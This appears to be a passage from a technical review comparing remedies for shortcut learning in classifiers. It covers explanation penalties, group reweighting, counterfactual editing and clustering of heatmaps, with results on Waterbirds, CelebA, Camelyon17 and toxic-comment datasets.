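Petryk, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *On Guiding Visual Attention with Language Specification*, tested this case on a version of Waterbirds with 3,694 landbirds on land, 1,101 waterbirds on water and nothing in the other two groups. Nobody marked any images. Their method, GALS, gets its masks from CLIP, a vision-language model trained on 400 million captioned images:

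1. Write a phrase that names the relevant object. They used "an image of a bird" and "a photo of a bird".
2. For each training image, use Grad-CAM to find the regions that make CLIP match the image to the phrase. Average the two heatmaps and scale the result to between 0 and 1, giving a map A.
3. Train a classifier with a penalty on its input gradients wherever A is low:

loss = label loss + λ × Σ | ∂y/∂x × (1 − A) |

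The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent when the background matched the bird in 95% or 100% of the training images. All figures except those for CLIP are averages over ten runs. ABN is a network that learns its own attention map without guidance.

| Method | 95% matched | 100% matched |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 73.1 | 34.3 |
| Class reweighting | 73.7 | 34.8 |
| ABN | 65.0 | 41.6 |
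| CLIP, without further training | 43.5 | 43.5 |
| GALS | 76.5 | 56.7 |

With full correlation, GALS gained 22 points over standard training, while reweighting the classes gained almost nothing. CLIP was poor at distinguishing waterbirds from landbirds, so it mainly helped by locating the bird.

Exceptions in the training data helped even more. The 95% version contains 240 images that break the correlation, and standard training on it reached 73.1%, well above what GALS reached without such images. A few hundred such images, if a developer can find or make them, may help more than the phrases do.

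The same images can also be used to train a model to classify the background, so the training set doesn't determine which of the two tasks the developer wants. When Petryk and colleagues relabelled the test images by background and used phrases such as "a photo of a landscape", GALS raised worst-group accuracy from 72.9% to 80.2%.

GALS did benefit somewhat from the validation data. The researchers chose its settings on the 95% version, where the validation set is balanced, and choosing settings on a balanced set already favours networks that ignore the background.

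### Boxes on 48 images

Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, removed this help by keeping the full correlation in the validation set. They used boxes around the birds in a random 1% of the training images, or about 48. Their penalty rewards the network for placing its positive attributions inside the box:

loss = label loss − λ × (positive attribution inside the box / all positive attribution)

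This lets the network use any part of the box. They also trained networks to classify the background instead, marking everything outside the box as relevant.

The two tasks have identical training labels. On a test image whose bird and background disagree, every answer is right for one task and wrong for the other. Accuracy on the bird is therefore 100% minus accuracy on the background, so the reverse experiment can serve as the inverted-mask control that many studies lack. The table gives percentage accuracy on the bird, with the last column calculated by this subtraction. A B-cos network is designed so that its explanations account exactly for its outputs. Guidance was applied at the input layer of the B-cos network and the final layer of ResNet-50.

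| Network | Test images | No guidance | Bird marked | Background marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-cos | Waterbirds on land | 43.4 | 56.1 | 37.2 |
| B-cos | Landbirds on water | 37.2 | 40.4 | 29.8 |
| ResNet-50 | Waterbirds on land | 53.7 | 60.7 | 43.5 |
| ResNet-50 | Landbirds on water | 39.6 | 56.1 | 40.6 |

Marking the bird raised accuracy in every row, and marking the background lowered it in three of the four. General regularisation would not move accuracy in opposite directions, so the content of the masks mattered here. Results varied between runs, with standard deviations of up to 7 points for ResNet-50 with the bird marked.

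Rao and colleagues report that guidance raised the B-cos network's accuracy on waterbirds on land, which they call the worst group, from 43.4% to 56.1%. This headline gain is less impressive because the network was less accurate on landbirds on water, where guidance added only 3.2 points. The choice of layer also mattered. When guidance acted on the input layer of ResNet-50, accuracy on waterbirds on land fell from 53.7% to 47.9%.

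ResNet-50 reached 56.1% worst-group accuracy with final-layer guidance, close to the 56.7% that GALS reached with two phrases. Networks trained on data with exceptions to the shortcut scored far higher.

The boxes can be imprecise. On PASCAL VOC, a collection of everyday photographs, Rao and colleagues found that enlarging the training boxes by up to 50% hardly changed how well the explanations located the objects. A different penalty, which pushes the network to use the whole box evenly, did worse as the boxes grew. With boxes on only 25 images, the share of attribution inside the boxes rose by up to 23 percentage points. These measurements concern the explanations and do not show how imprecise boxes affect reliance on a shortcut.

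### When nobody can mark the shortcut

Now suppose the shortcut is a warm tint, with the original 20 exceptions. Masks don't help with this or any other colour cast, however many images people mark. Petryk and colleagues acknowledge this limit and give the example of estimating a person's age when race is the spurious feature.

Group labels don't require knowing where the shortcut is in the image. An annotator only has to mark whether each photograph has the tint. Sometimes even that is unnecessary. In Camelyon17, for example, the colour of the tissue depends on the hospital, which the records identify. RR-ClArC can also represent a tint, as it represented the brightening in the X-rays.

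The next table combines the two conditions. "New examples" means edited or newly collected images that break the correlation.

| | People can mark the shortcut | People cannot mark the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Some exceptions in the training data | Masks, shortcut labels, group labels, new examples | Shortcut labels, group labels, new examples |
| No exceptions | Masks, new examples | New examples |

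Even Bassi and colleagues' success in the bottom-right case relied on new examples, which they used to train the teacher.

### A predictor with good reason to use the shortcut

In the examples so far, the core feature was enough to determine the label. In other tasks, the spurious feature carries information about the label that the core feature lacks, so a model that ignored it would predict worse on data like its training data.

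*Entangled by Design* (Vlontzos, Papanastasiou and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in models that learn from tables. An in-context learner receives labelled rows, called its context, and predicts a new row without changing its weights. In the paper's example, a hospital predicts patients' recovery. Some measurements reflect a patient's health, and others reflect an offset in the hospital's equipment. The offset does not affect recovery, but unrecorded demographic factors affect both which equipment a patient encounters and how well the patient recovers.

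For ridge regression, a linear method that keeps weights small, they derive the best weights exactly. If the health signal C and the offset S each have a variance of 1 and are unrelated, the weights are

w_C = ρ_C / (1 + λ) and w_S = α × ρ_S / (α² + λ),

where ρ_C and ρ_S are the covariances of C and S with recovery, α is the scale on which the offset appears in the table, and λ is the strength of regularisation. With ρ_C = 0.3, ρ_S = 0.7, α = 1 and very weak regularisation, the weights are about 0.3 and 0.7. With λ = 1, they are 0.15 and 0.35. The weight on the offset is zero only if ρ_S is zero, so the best predictor keeps using the offset as long as it correlates with recovery in the context.

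Adding more rows does not solve the problem, because the weights converge to these values. The researchers measured reliance by swapping in a different offset, then a different health signal, and dividing the average change in the prediction after the first swap by the average change after the second. When the offset was strongly correlated with the outcome, this ratio rose from 2.0 with 16 rows to 3.5 with 512. It also rose from 3.1 to 5.0 for TabPFN, a pretrained network for tables. When the correlation was weak, more rows reduced the ratio. The proof covers only ridge regression, so the evidence for TabPFN is experimental.

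The paper's main remedy changes the data by adding a copy of each row with the same outcome but another hospital's offset. This cut TabPFN's ratio by 98.8%, from 5.78 to 0.07. The remedy requires data from at least two hospitals, hospital labels, and an estimate of which columns carry the offset.

Reducing reliance did not always improve predictions. At new hospitals, TabPFN's error barely changed, from 3.49 to 3.54, while ridge regression's fell from 5.15 to 3.39. Vlontzos and colleagues also used measurements of 16,382 pancreatic cells from five sequencing technologies, with an artificial link between the technology's effect and the outcome. They had to estimate which dimensions were spurious. Swapping cut the ratio from 3.42 to 0.38 but raised the error on new technologies from 1.74 to 9.12. They attribute the higher error to swapped rows that did not resemble data from any real technology.

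### Can explanations reveal an unknown shortcut?

People can label or mask a shortcut only after noticing it. Inspecting the model's explanations, the natural way to look for one, often failed to reveal the artefacts that Adebayo and colleagues planted in one class of X-rays or dog photographs. These were a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They counted a network as relying on an artefact if adding it to images from other classes changed the network's answer to the associated class more than 85% of the time, and used networks below 10% as clean comparisons.

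A developer who doesn't know about the tag may look only at images without it. The researchers therefore compared how the two kinds of network's outputs were explained on untagged images. If the explanations look alike, the developer gets no warning. The researchers tested attributions, rankings of the most influential training examples, and concept scores, which measure how strongly the output responds to a concept vector. None reliably distinguished the two kinds of network.

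The researchers also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some saw explanations, others saw only predictions, and one group was told about possible shortcuts. Without that information, no type of explanation helped people identify the unreliable classifiers. With it, only concept scores helped, and only when the artefact was visible. Someone must name the concept before it can be scored, so concept scores can only test for shortcuts that people already suspect.

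*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts, and proposes a way to score different types of explanation on the same scale.

### Turning explanations into group labels

Looking at many explanations together may reveal patterns that single heatmaps do not. Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) works as follows:

1. Compute a heatmap h_i for every image.
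2. Measure the similarity of each pair, for example with exp(−‖h_i − h_j‖² / 2σ²), where σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance.
3. Use the similarities to place the heatmaps in a space with few dimensions, and look for clusters.
4. Have a person inspect each cluster and decide what the network was using.

All images in a cluster then get the same shortcut label, and any method that needs group labels can use these labels. Delzer and Bender compared them with the true labels. The table shows the results for their datasets with groups of 490, 10, 10 and 490 images. Accuracy is the share of images assigned to a small group that belonged there.

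| Shortcut | Sizes of the small groups found | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Background brightness (Squares) | 10 and 11 | 100% and 82% |
| Watermark (smiling) | 30 and 12 | 20% and 58% |
| Colour cast (Camelyon17) | one not found, 11 | 73% for the group found |
| Gender (blond hair) | none | no usable labels |

The labels were close to perfect for the simple brightness shortcut. For the watermarks, SpRAy assigned 30 images to the group of unsmiling faces with bold watermarks, but only 6 belonged there.

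Balancing with such labels does not remove the correlation. If all four watermark groups that SpRAy found counted equally, bold watermarks would still make up about 70% of the weight for smiling faces and 10% for unsmiling ones. A watermark detector would still predict smiling with about 80% accuracy, compared with 98% on the original data and 50% after correct balancing. In Delzer and Bender's experiments, corrections with SpRAy labels were also generally weaker than those with true labels.

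SpRAy sometimes found other features instead. In the hair-colour images, it often grouped people by background colour rather than gender. In Camelyon17, it picked out a few images with a black bar, all of them showing healthy tissue. Delzer and Bender think both features were correlated with the labels by chance. These discoveries would be useful to someone searching for unknown shortcuts, but they did not provide the labels the researchers wanted.

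Producing the labels also required prior knowledge. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable groups, so the researchers drew boundaries by hand on two-dimensional plots after trying many settings. They knew which shortcut they were looking for, and they doubt that someone without that knowledge would have got the same results. The small groups had only ten images each, which probably made it harder to recognise a pattern across their heatmaps.

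*ExMap* (2024) reports better results from a similar idea. It clusters heatmaps to create group labels for the validation data, then applies existing methods that need such labels. On several benchmarks, including some with more than one shortcut, this brought performance closer to that of methods that use true labels.

### Letting a vision-language model review the explanations

GALS uses a vision-language model to find the relevant object. Koebler, Kuhn and colleagues, in *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models*, use one to judge what a trained classifier relies on. An expert writes a short description of each class, and the rest is automatic:

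1. Select the training images on which the classifier is most confident, because shortcuts tend to make it confident.
2. Compute a heatmap for each image and divide it into regions around the places that most support the prediction.
3. Give the vision-language model the image, the regions, the correct label and the description, and ask which regions are relevant.
4. Have a language model turn each assessment into a yes or no, using a few examples judged by people.
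5. Fine-tune the classifier with RRR, using the irrelevant regions as the mask.

In one test, a classifier had to detect arthritis in knee X-rays. Half of the healthy knees and 2.5% of the arthritic ones had a hospital tag in the image. Among 256 images selected for the classifier's confident predictions, 56% had tags, compared with 25% under random selection. So the classifier's confidence helped to find the shortcut without group labels.

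The quality of the judgements depended on the model. The table shows how often a region flagged as irrelevant contained part of the tag, and the gain in worst-group accuracy, averaged over seven runs.

| Vision-language model | Correct flags | Gain in worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 42% | 9 points |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 16 points |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 20 points |

More accurate judgements were associated with larger gains, although the gains with GPT-4o and GPT-5 varied between runs by 6 and 9 points respectively. Even the weakest model raised worst-group accuracy by 9 points, even though most of the regions it flagged contained no part of the tag. Some of that gain may come from penalising other irrelevant regions, or from regularisation, which a random-mask control would reveal.

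The gain also depended on how the method divided the heatmap. When Koebler and colleagues divided it with a program that outlines visible objects instead, the flags were just as accurate, but the gain fell from 16 to 11 points. That program often put the tag and part of the knee in the same region, so the penalty covered both.

On the knee images, subsampling raised worst-group accuracy more than the new method did, but it considerably reduced average group accuracy, which the new method preserved. The new method also worked on images of skin lesions with coloured patches. There, the vision-language model flagged nearly everything outside the lesion, including shadows and reflections that nobody had mentioned.

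The expert's description still has to identify the core feature or the shortcut clearly enough for the model to apply it. Koebler and colleagues note that experts often recognise a condition by intuition and may struggle to describe the pattern, and that the core feature and the shortcut may overlap in the image.

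## Which remedy does better when both are tested on the same task?

Researchers often compare explanation penalties with standard training or with each other, so their results don't show whether fixing the data would have worked better. A direct comparison should start from the same network and give every method the same images and the same information about the shortcut. Delzer and Bender come closest to such a comparison, in a setting where very few examples break the correlation.

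### Five corrections of the same networks

They used nine versions of five datasets. Squares, smiling faces, hair colour and Camelyon17 come in two versions, each with 800 training images and 200 validation images. The symmetric versions have groups of 490, 10, 10 and 490 images, and the asymmetric versions have groups of 250, 250, 490 and 10. In the asymmetric version of the faces dataset, for example, half of the unsmiling faces have a bold watermark, but only 2% of the smiling faces do. Each group of 10 has only eight training images.

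The fifth dataset, Follicles, contains 1,507 microscope images of ovarian follicles. The task is to tell resting follicles from growing ones by their layers of cells. The shortcut is size, because growing follicles are usually larger. This correlation occurs naturally and is weaker than those in the symmetric versions of the other datasets. The smallest group has 93 training images.

For each version, the researchers trained one ResNet-18, a small image network, in the standard way and then applied five corrections to it separately. DFR and Group DRO change how much different training examples count. RR-ClArC penalises sensitivity to the shortcut's concept vector, P-ClArC removes that concept from the activations, and CFKD adds edited images. Every method except CFKD received the true shortcut labels. The table shows average group accuracy on test images, in per cent, with unweighted means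 in the last two rows.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | Group DRO | DFR | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 61.3 | 52.1 | 79.6 | 78.6 | 94.5 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 77.1 | 73.9 | 92.4 | 85.2 | 91.5 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 56.3 | 57.5 | 68.7 | 65.9 | 79.6 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | 64.0 | 58.2 | 80.5 | 65.6 | 86.6 |
| Hair colour, symmetric | 72.7 | 73.0 | 73.1 | 74.5 | 74.4 | 79.1 |
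| Hair colour, asymmetric | 76.2 | 77.2 | 76.9 | 78.6 | 77.1 | 87.2 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 | 72.6 | 63.2 | 81.3 | 72.1 | 78.7 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 81.0 | 81.8 | 75.1 | 81.5 | 75.4 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 79.2 | 82.7 | 79.8 | 76.6 | 83.9 |
| Mean | 64.7 | 71.3 | 68.8 | 78.9 | 75.2 | 84.1 |
| Mean worst-group accuracy | 22.3 | 48.4 | 35.8 | 60.5 | 47.9 | 63.4 |

CFKD did best on six of the nine versions and RR-ClArC on two. In worst-group accuracy, CFKD's mean lead over RR-ClArC was smaller, at three points, and Group DRO tied with P-ClArC instead of trailing it.

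Delzer and Bender conclude that methods based on explanations generally did better than the others. They count P-ClArC, RR-ClArC and CFKD as explanation-based, but only RR-ClArC adds an explanation penalty to the loss, so CFKD's success is not evidence that such penalties help.

### The penalty against Group DRO

The comparison between RR-ClArC and Group DRO is the most closely matched, because both retrained the same network on the same images with the same shortcut labels and without new examples. RR-ClArC had higher average group accuracy than Group DRO on eight of the nine versions, with a mean lead of 7.6 points. It also outperformed DFR on seven.

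Most of RR-ClArC's lead over Group DRO comes from the simplest shortcuts. It led by an average of 15.6 points on the four versions with a planted background brightness or watermark, and by 1.3 points on the other five. On hair colour, its worst-group accuracy was still 16 points higher on the symmetric version and 23 points higher on the asymmetric one. The two methods' average accuracies there were almost equal, so RR-ClArC mainly spread the errors more evenly across the groups.

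The order reversed on asymmetric Camelyon17, where the shortcut is a colour cast. DFR, P-ClArC and Group DRO each raised average group accuracy by about six points, while RR-ClArC and CFKD did not raise it. Worst-group accuracy was 75.6% with Group DRO, 54.9% with RR-ClArC and 36.2% with CFKD, which was below the uncorrected network's 42.1%. The researchers could not tell from CFKD's edited images what had gone wrong, partly because judging such images takes expertise in tissue samples.

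Squares shows more directly what the networks relied on. Only two features matter, so Delzer and Bender could plot a network's answer for every combination of foreground and background brightness. A network that ignores the shortcut changes its answer only when the foreground changes. On the symmetric version, the uncorrected network's answers depended almost entirely on the background, and DFR barely changed this. Group DRO classified about half of the exceptions correctly, but its decision boundary was irregular and it lost some accuracy in the large groups. RR-ClArC corrected more of the exceptions without that loss, and its boundary on the asymmetric version was close to ideal. CFKD's boundary was close to ideal on both versions.

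### How fair was the test?

DFR was at a severe disadvantage because it works best on images the network has not trained on. To give every method the same data, Delzer and Bender took 32 images from the original training set, eight per group. In most cases the network already classified all 32 correctly, so retraining had almost nothing to correct.

Follicles is the exception, and it supports this explanation. DFR had 372 images there, and the network initially misclassified 18.4% of them. DFR came second, behind CFKD and ahead of RR-ClArC and Group DRO.

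Group DRO normally trains a network from the start, before it has memorised anything. Delzer and Bender instead used it to repair a finished network whose training loss was often already close to zero. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) suggests that the set-up can matter a lot. It used Group DRO to refit only the last layer of a fixed network and got 65.4% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, compared with a published 91.4%. The paper cautions that it also used a deliberately simple training procedure and a different evaluation set. Delzer and Bender's version was less restricted because Group DRO could change every layer.

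The methods also received unequal tuning. The researchers tried one setting for DFR and five values of weight decay for Group DRO. For P-ClArC, they tried 52 combinations of 13 places in the network, two classes from which to compute the concept vector, and two ways of computing it. RR-ClArC also needed a penalty strength, which they searched for between 0.1 and 10 million.

A wider search usually helps, but the validation set had only two images in each small group, so a network could get them all right by luck. Suppose a corrected network gets half of the exceptions right. In a symmetric dataset, it has a 1 in 16 chance of classifying all four exceptional validation images correctly. If someone tries 100 such networks and their errors are independent, about six will get all four right.

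Some of the chosen settings were not the best ones for the test images. On asymmetric hair colour, P-ClArC did best on the validation images when applied after the first layer, but its test accuracy was highest after the sixth. On Follicles, a different concept vector would have given P-ClArC 81.1% instead of 76.6%. Delzer and Bender think Group DRO's results were steadier partly because it had fewer settings to choose. The wide search may therefore have lowered the concept-vector methods' accuracy.

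Small differences in the table mean little because each dataset had only one starting network. On Follicles, four of the five corrections have the same worst-group accuracy, 66.7%, probably because the smallest group had only about a dozen test images.

The researchers repeated the comparison using shortcut labels from SpRAy, the method that clusters heatmaps, on the five versions where those labels were usable. RR-ClArC now beat Group DRO only on the two versions of Squares, where the labels were almost perfect. On Follicles, RR-ClArC scored 68.8%, below the uncorrected network's 72.5%. P-ClArC used the same kind of concept vector but still improved on the uncorrected network on all five versions.

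On symmetric Squares, RR-ClArC scored 86.8% with SpRAy's labels and 79.6% with the true ones. SpRAy's labels can't be more accurate than the true ones, so the seven-point difference gives a rough idea of how much the choice of model can change a result. The difference is about as large as RR-ClArC's mean lead over Group DRO.

### Where does CFKD's advantage come from?

CFKD received no shortcut labels, but its reviewer was a network trained on balanced data. A developer with enough balanced data could use that network as the classifier, or use the data for DFR. The result matters in practice only if a person can replace the network as reviewer.

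Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, tested this and several other possible sources of the gain. The two studies share authors, and most of the main results in the 2025 paper are identical to the symmetric and Follicles rows above, so the paper is not independent confirmation. The DFR results differ, which shows that even the same group of researchers can get quite different results from one baseline. DFR scored 71.9% instead of 63.2% on Camelyon17, 77.5% instead of 73.1% on hair colour, and 73.3% instead of 82.7% on Follicles.

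One control used the same image generator to alter training images without targeting features the network relied on. Average group accuracy did not change on hair colour, Camelyon17 or Follicles. It rose from 51.1% to 54.9% on Squares and from 51.3% to 63.1% on the watermarked faces, where CFKD reached 94.5% and 79.6% respectively. More varied images alone therefore do not account for CFKD's results. The explanations helped by directing the edits at the features that changed the network's answers.

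Bender and colleagues also compared reviewers on a version of Squares with a weaker correlation. The classifier improved when the reviewer was a person, a program that checked edits against a mask of the core feature, or the network trained on balanced data, and it improved most with the network. A reviewer that accepted or rejected edits at random reduced the classifier to chance performance. Like the random masks, this control partly measures the harm from wrong labels. The comparison with unaimed edits is more informative because it adds no wrong answers from a reviewer.

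The gain depended heavily on which generator produced the counterfactual explanations. On Camelyon17, the researchers' own generator raised average group accuracy from 55.3% for the uncorrected network to 78.7%. With three other generators, accuracy was 55.3%, 48.4% and 50.8%, so none of them improved on the uncorrected network.

CFKD improved the classifier even when the planted feature had no correlation with the label, which suggests that removing the shortcut is only part of what it does. Bender and colleagues suggest that the reviewer passed on information about other, unknown spurious features. The student may also have learned the task better in general from the reviewer, whose training data included examples that the student never saw. RR-ClArC achieved a similar improvement without a planted correlation, after an extensive search for settings, so part of its gain elsewhere may also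 have come from something other than suppressing the shortcut.

As the correlation grew stronger, the accuracy of DFR and RR-ClArC fell sharply, while CFKD's changed little. With more training images, DFR and RR-ClArC improved faster than CFKD but remained below it. The gap was also smaller for a pretrained network. On Camelyon17, CFKD beat DFR by 6.8 points with a ResNet-18 trained from scratch. With UNI, a large network pretrained on tissue images, the lead was 2.3 points when the researchers fine-tuned the whole network and 1.6 when they trained only a final layer.

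### Penalties against added counterexamples

The same masks can be used in an explanation loss or in CAIPI, which adds altered copies of the marked images to the training set. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* compares five such losses with CAIPI.

The losses include RRR, CDEP, HINT, RRR-G and RBR. RRR-G replaces RRR's input gradients with Grad-CAM heatmaps. RBR also penalises the marked pixels, but it measures their importance with influence functions, which require second derivatives. The tests used Decoy-MNIST, whose images contain grey squares, and a version of it with pictures of clothing.

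Standard training scored 78.9% on the digits and 58.3% on the clothing. The table shows changes from these scores in percentage points. Incomplete masks covered only part of the square, and arbitrary masks did not correspond to it.

| Method | Digits, correct | Digits, incomplete | Digits, arbitrary | Clothing, correct | Clothing, incomplete | Clothing, arbitrary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRR | +19.9 | +19.6 | +3.3 | +31.1 | +24.2 | +1.4 |
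| RRR-G | +18.5 | +9.5 | −4.2 | +20.3 | +12.4 | +7.9 |
| RBR | +20.2 | +17.2 | −22.1 | +29.3 | +16.0 | −37.3 |
| CDEP | +18.2 | +17.9 | +17.8 | +18.4 | +16.8 | +12.2 |
| HINT | +17.7 | +17.7 | +4.1 | −0.1 | +21.0 | −3.2 |
| CAIPI | +20.0 | +6.7 | +0.3 | +29.4 | +3.4 | −1.2 |

With correct masks, RRR and CAIPI scored within two points of each other and restored the accuracy a network reaches without any squares. Both gained little or nothing from arbitrary masks, so the content of the masks mattered. CDEP fails this control on the digits, where arbitrary masks helped almost as much as correct ones. On the clothing, HINT oddly worked with incomplete masks but not with correct ones.

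The two uses of a mask differ most when the mask is imperfect. If it covers only half of the grey square, RRR still makes the network less sensitive to that half, which was enough to recover most of the accuracy. CAIPI's copies keep the other half, which still reveals the label. CAIPI also needed considerably more masks than RRR, which overcame the shortcut on the digits with a few dozen.

Earlier tests with other explanation methods left some doubt about whether RRR had removed the shortcut on the digits or only hidden it. CAIPI is a useful comparison because it changes the training data and does not train on heatmaps. With input gradients, which RRR penalises, 0.0% of the highlighting fell on the square for RRR and 7.3% for CAIPI. The shares were 13.3% and 14.7% with Grad-CAM, and 32.1% and 36.9% with LIME. Neither method trained on Grad-CAM or LIME, and by those two measures the penalty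 and the changed data had almost the same effect. The remaining highlighting is therefore not specific to explanation penalties.

Neither use of the masks improved test accuracy on a set of skin lesion photographs with coloured patches. Standard training scored 88.4%, RRR 88.1% and CAIPI 87.5%. RRR halved the patches' share of the input gradients, from 33.2% to 16.6%, while CAIPI hardly changed it (32.7%). After training with RRR, the heatmaps highlighted dark corners in the photographs, another possible shortcut that the researchers had not known about.

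### A penalty on top of balanced data

Developers can also combine the remedies. Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez (2026), in *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)*, train two networks at the same time, one to predict the label and the other to predict the shortcut. They compute a Grad-CAM heatmap for each and penalise the similarity between the two:

loss = label loss + λ_c × shortcut loss + λ_sim × similarity of the heatmaps

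For the face photographs, the second network learns to tell bold watermarks from faint ones, so its heatmap should mark the corner. The penalty then pushes the smile network's heatmap away from that corner. Nobody has to draw a mask, but every training photograph needs a watermark label. The method roughly doubles the training time.

The researchers tried several measures of similarity between heatmaps, including the negative of the average absolute difference and cosine similarity, which compares the heatmaps' patterns regardless of overall brightness. They tested on familiar datasets and on Spawrious, a collection of computer-generated images of dogs in which the background helps predict the breed. The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs.

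| Dataset | Standard training | Group DRO | eX2L, absolute difference | eX2L, cosine | Range of all five eX2L versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 23.7 | 86.0 | 87.5 | 85.7 | 85.1–87.5 |
| Colored MNIST | 25.1 | 63.8 | 67.6 | 66.2 | 65.1–67.6 |
| CelebA hair colour | 39.6 | 84.1 | 82.6 | 84.1 | 80.9–84.1 |
| Spawrious, easy | 84.1 | 90.3 | 88.1 | 87.7 | 81.8–88.1 |
| Spawrious, hard | 54.9 | 54.4 | 66.3 | 64.3 | 38.0–66.3 |

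eX2L's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds is 64 points higher than standard training's, but this gap doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty, because eX2L also draws its training batches equally from all groups, while standard training used the original proportions. Balancing made a large difference in the preliminary tests, where Medina and colleagues tried 11 measures of similarity, each with and without balanced batches. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy on validation images was 79.7–85.7% with balanced batches and 15.8–53.4% without, and the absolute difference scored highest in both cases. On the coloured digits, none of the 11 versions got above 22.4% without balancing.

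The penalty rarely worked on its own, and the experiments lack a control with balanced batches alone. The closest substitute is Group DRO, which used the same balanced batches and no heatmaps. The best version of eX2L beat Group DRO by 1.5 points on Waterbirds and 3.8 on the coloured digits, and tied with it on CelebA. Choosing the best of five versions on each dataset favours eX2L a little.

The baselines were also weak. Standard training on Waterbirds usually reaches a worst-group accuracy of at least 60%. Medina and colleagues got an average of 23.7%, with a standard deviation of 21 points, even though they had changed the group proportions so that only 58–77% of each kind of bird appeared on its usual background. Their Group DRO score was about five points below the published one. They left out JTT and DFR because these methods train in two stages.

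*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) includes the control that eX2L lacks, which is rebalancing alone. It compares this with rebalancing plus various penalties that separate the features used for the diagnosis from those that encode the shortcut. These penalties act on internal features and involve no explanations. Only one of them, which reduces distance correlation (a measure of statistical dependence), improved results more than rebalancing alone when added to it.

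eX2L has its clearest lead on the hard version of Spawrious, where it scored 11.9 points higher than Group DRO. Each breed appears with two backgrounds in the training images and with others in the test images. The training set has no images from the groups that would break the correlation, so balancing cannot help, and Group DRO did no better than standard training. The heatmap penalty doesn't need those groups. But eX2L's standard deviation over the three runs was 8.7 points, and three of its five versions scored below standard training. Its lead over Group DRO fell to 2.8 points when the researchers replaced their ResNet-50 with ConvNeXt-Base, a newer and larger network.

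Besides accuracy, Medina and colleagues measured the distance between the Waterbirds networks' internal representations of land and water backgrounds. It was 128 with Group DRO and 20 with eX2L. This suggests that the penalty changed more than the heatmaps, though it had little effect on accuracy. They did not swap the backgrounds behind the same birds, which would have shown whether the predictions depended less on the background.

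### When exceptions are plentiful or absent

DFR's poor results with eight exceptions per group do not carry over to larger datasets. Delzer and Bender kept these groups small on purpose, because DFR and Group DRO had already done well with hundreds of exceptions. For the full-size datasets, *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) lists published worst-group accuracies for DFR of 92.9% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA, close to those of Group DRO. *Deep Attention Reweighting* (2026) also found DFR consistently competitive, and in several settings better than subsampling, reweighting and Group DRO.

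*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* also tests its own correction, which uses gradients to find the internal concepts behind the shortcut and needs no shortcut labels or retraining. The correction raised worst-group accuracy from 45.9% to 63.8% on Waterbirds and from 43.4% to 53.8% on CelebA. The paper attributes the remaining gap to working without shortcut labels or retraining. The Waterbirds network was also smaller than the one used for the published figures.

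CelebA is the best available test of an explanation penalty when many training examples break the spurious correlation, since its full training set has over a thousand blond men. Medina and colleagues found no advantage over Group DRO there. They suggest that the heatmaps for hair colour and gender necessarily overlap, because both classifiers use the same parts of the head. The absolute difference, their best measure on Waterbirds, penalises this overlap strictly and did worse than Group DRO on CelebA. Heo and colleagues did beat Group DRO with their penalties, but they had a mask for every example.

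The comparison changes when the spurious feature always matches the label, because reweighting and subsampling then have no exceptions to work with. Fel and colleagues penalised reliance on the background in a version of Waterbirds where it always matched the bird. Starting from DINOv2, a large pretrained image network, they report ceiling worst-group accuracy in three training regimes. They obtained a similar result on chest X-rays in which a spurious feature always agreed with the diagnosis. CFKD also remained effective in Bender and colleagues' experiments when two of the four groups were empty. Nobody has compared these two approaches on the same data.

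## Do the findings hold for language models?

In text, a shortcut is often a single word. People on discussion sites often write "gay" or "Muslim" as part of an attack, so a classifier trained on their comments can learn to treat the word itself as a sign of abuse and flag harmless sentences that contain it. An explanation penalty suits this problem because one list of words can serve as the mask for every text.

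### Identity words in toxic comments

Liu and Avci (2019), in *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, trained a small convolutional network on 95,692 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, of which 9.7% were toxic. It gave "I am gay" a toxicity probability of 0.915 and "I am straight" one of 0.085. They then added a penalty on integrated gradients, which sum slopes along a path of inputs:

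loss = label loss + λ × Σ (a_i − t_i)²

Here a_i is the attribution of word i, and the target t_i is 0 for every identity term on a list. The penalty applies only to these terms. After this training, the two sentences scored 0.141 and 0.144.

They compared the penalty with two simpler changes. One multiplied the loss by 10 for comments containing an identity term, and the other replaced all identity terms with a single special token. They tested the models on ordinary comments and on template sentences, such as "Hug ___" and "You are a moronic ___", filled with different identity terms. The false-positive gap is the sum, over all terms, of the absolute difference between each term's false-positive rate and the overall rate.

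| Training | F1, ordinary comments | AUC, templates | False-positive gap | False-negative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.728 | 0.885 | 2.77 | 3.51 |
| Identity comments weighted by 10 | 0.739 | 0.850 | 2.90 | 3.06 |
| Identity terms replaced | 0.607 | 0.930 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Explanation penalty | 0.752 | 0.952 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

The gaps measure predictions, not attributions, so the penalty changed the network's behavior as well as its explanations. But replacing the listed terms closed both gaps completely, which implies that the templates contained no identity terms outside the list. The test therefore can't show whether the network still relied on unlisted identity terms.

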